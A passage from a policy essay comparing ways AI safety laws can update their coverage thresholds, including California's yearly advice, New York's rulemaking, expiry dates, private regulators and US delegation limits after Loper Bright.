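California considered letting officials change the definitions themselves. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year, subject to approval by a new board. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power.

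Under the final law, the Department of Technology only makes recommendations, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Each year the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, whether the definitions could be simpler and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, so it has no track record yet. If it proposed a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators passed it that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

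The department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest models grow, this instruction could lead it to recommend a higher threshold that excludes models that are still dangerous. A model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer because a better one exists. Legislators should ask the department to consider what a model can do as well as how it compares with the newest ones.

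New York gave its officials more power. Its new AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, whose rulemaking authority Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. Officials cannot normally change a number that a legislature has enacted, so lowering the 10^26 threshold would probably require a new statute. But officials could write rules on questions the law leaves open, such as how to count the compute of a model trained on another model's output.

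To make a rule, the department publishes a proposal, takes public comments for at least 60 days, revises the text if necessary and adopts it. This process took about six months for its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, which it proposed in September 2016 and which took effect in March 2017. A major revision of those rules took about a year, from November 2022 to November 2023. Large developers will pay the AI office's costs in shares that the department sets, so they cannot cut off its funding. It is less certain whether the office can hire people who understand biology tests.

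### Laws that expire

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. In 2015, Congress passed a law with a ten-year limit that gave companies legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats. The law had support in both parties, but the protection lapsed on September 30, 2025, because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress restored it six weeks later in a bill that ended a government shutdown.

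For AI, an expiry date on the compute threshold would be safer than one on the whole law. A statute could set the threshold at 10^26 for three years and then lower it to 10^25 unless the legislature chose another figure. Companies would have a good reason to help legislators agree on a better definition, and the duty to test would continue even if legislators failed to agree.

### Competing private regulators

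Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical method in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain accident, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve those outcomes. Each AI company would have to choose a licensed regulator, pay it and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

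A private regulator could change its tests in weeks and pay specialists more than a government can. The verification organisations in California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act are a partial version of this idea, since they would assess developers but not write the rules.

The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent such leniency by checking each regulator's results. That could work for common harms, such as fraud, because officials could count cases and compare regulators. It would work much less well for rare disasters, such as one caused by a pathogen, because a careless regulator might go ten years without one and have the same record as a careful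 regulator.

The table compares the methods. The ratings are judgements, and several of the methods have little or no record in AI.

| Method | Speed | Legitimacy | Resistance to capture by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation by the Commission | Fast once somebody notices the model | Good; legislators wrote the criteria | Fairly good; independent scientists can raise the alarm |
| Delegated act | Several months or more | Good; Parliament or Council can block it | Moderate; few outsiders follow such details |
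| Code of practice | Under a year | Moderate; unelected experts write it | Moderate; drafters want companies to sign |
| Technical standards | Years | Weak; private bodies write them | Weak; companies supply many of the experts |
| California's yearly advice | About a year, if legislators agree | Very good; legislators decide | Weak; companies can lobby against each change |
| New York's rules | Six months to a year | Good; open to public comment | Moderate; depends on the office's expertise |
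| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Very good; legislators decide | Weak if the whole law lapses |
| Private regulators | Possibly weeks | Weak without close public control | Weak; companies choose and pay them |

### What Congress can delegate after Loper Bright

A federal law would face limits that do not apply in Europe. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may consider the agency's expertise.

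Suppose Congress required tests of "advanced" models without defining the word. The Commerce Department might conclude that the efficient model counted as advanced, and the developer could sue. A judge with no training in AI would then decide what Congress meant and would not be bound by the department's view. Broad language helps a law keep up with technology, but after *Loper Bright* it also leaves more of the updating to courts.

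Congress can avoid much of this by delegating explicitly. The court accepted that a statute may give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details. A judge then checks whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons. A bill should state that the under secretary may change the compute threshold by rule, and list the factors he or she must consider. It should also spell out any power to stop a release, because the court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance.

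Congress could probably let licensed private organisations propose tests for AI models, but a government official should approve any that bind developers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone and internet subsidy programme that a private company helps to run, partly because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so New York's courts will apply state law to the state's AI office.

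Congress could not copy the European veto over delegated acts. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing legislation and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. If an under secretary raised the threshold so high that no model qualified, Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to reverse it. Congress would be wise to set limits in advance, for example by letting the under secretary move the threshold no more than tenfold in either direction without a new statute.
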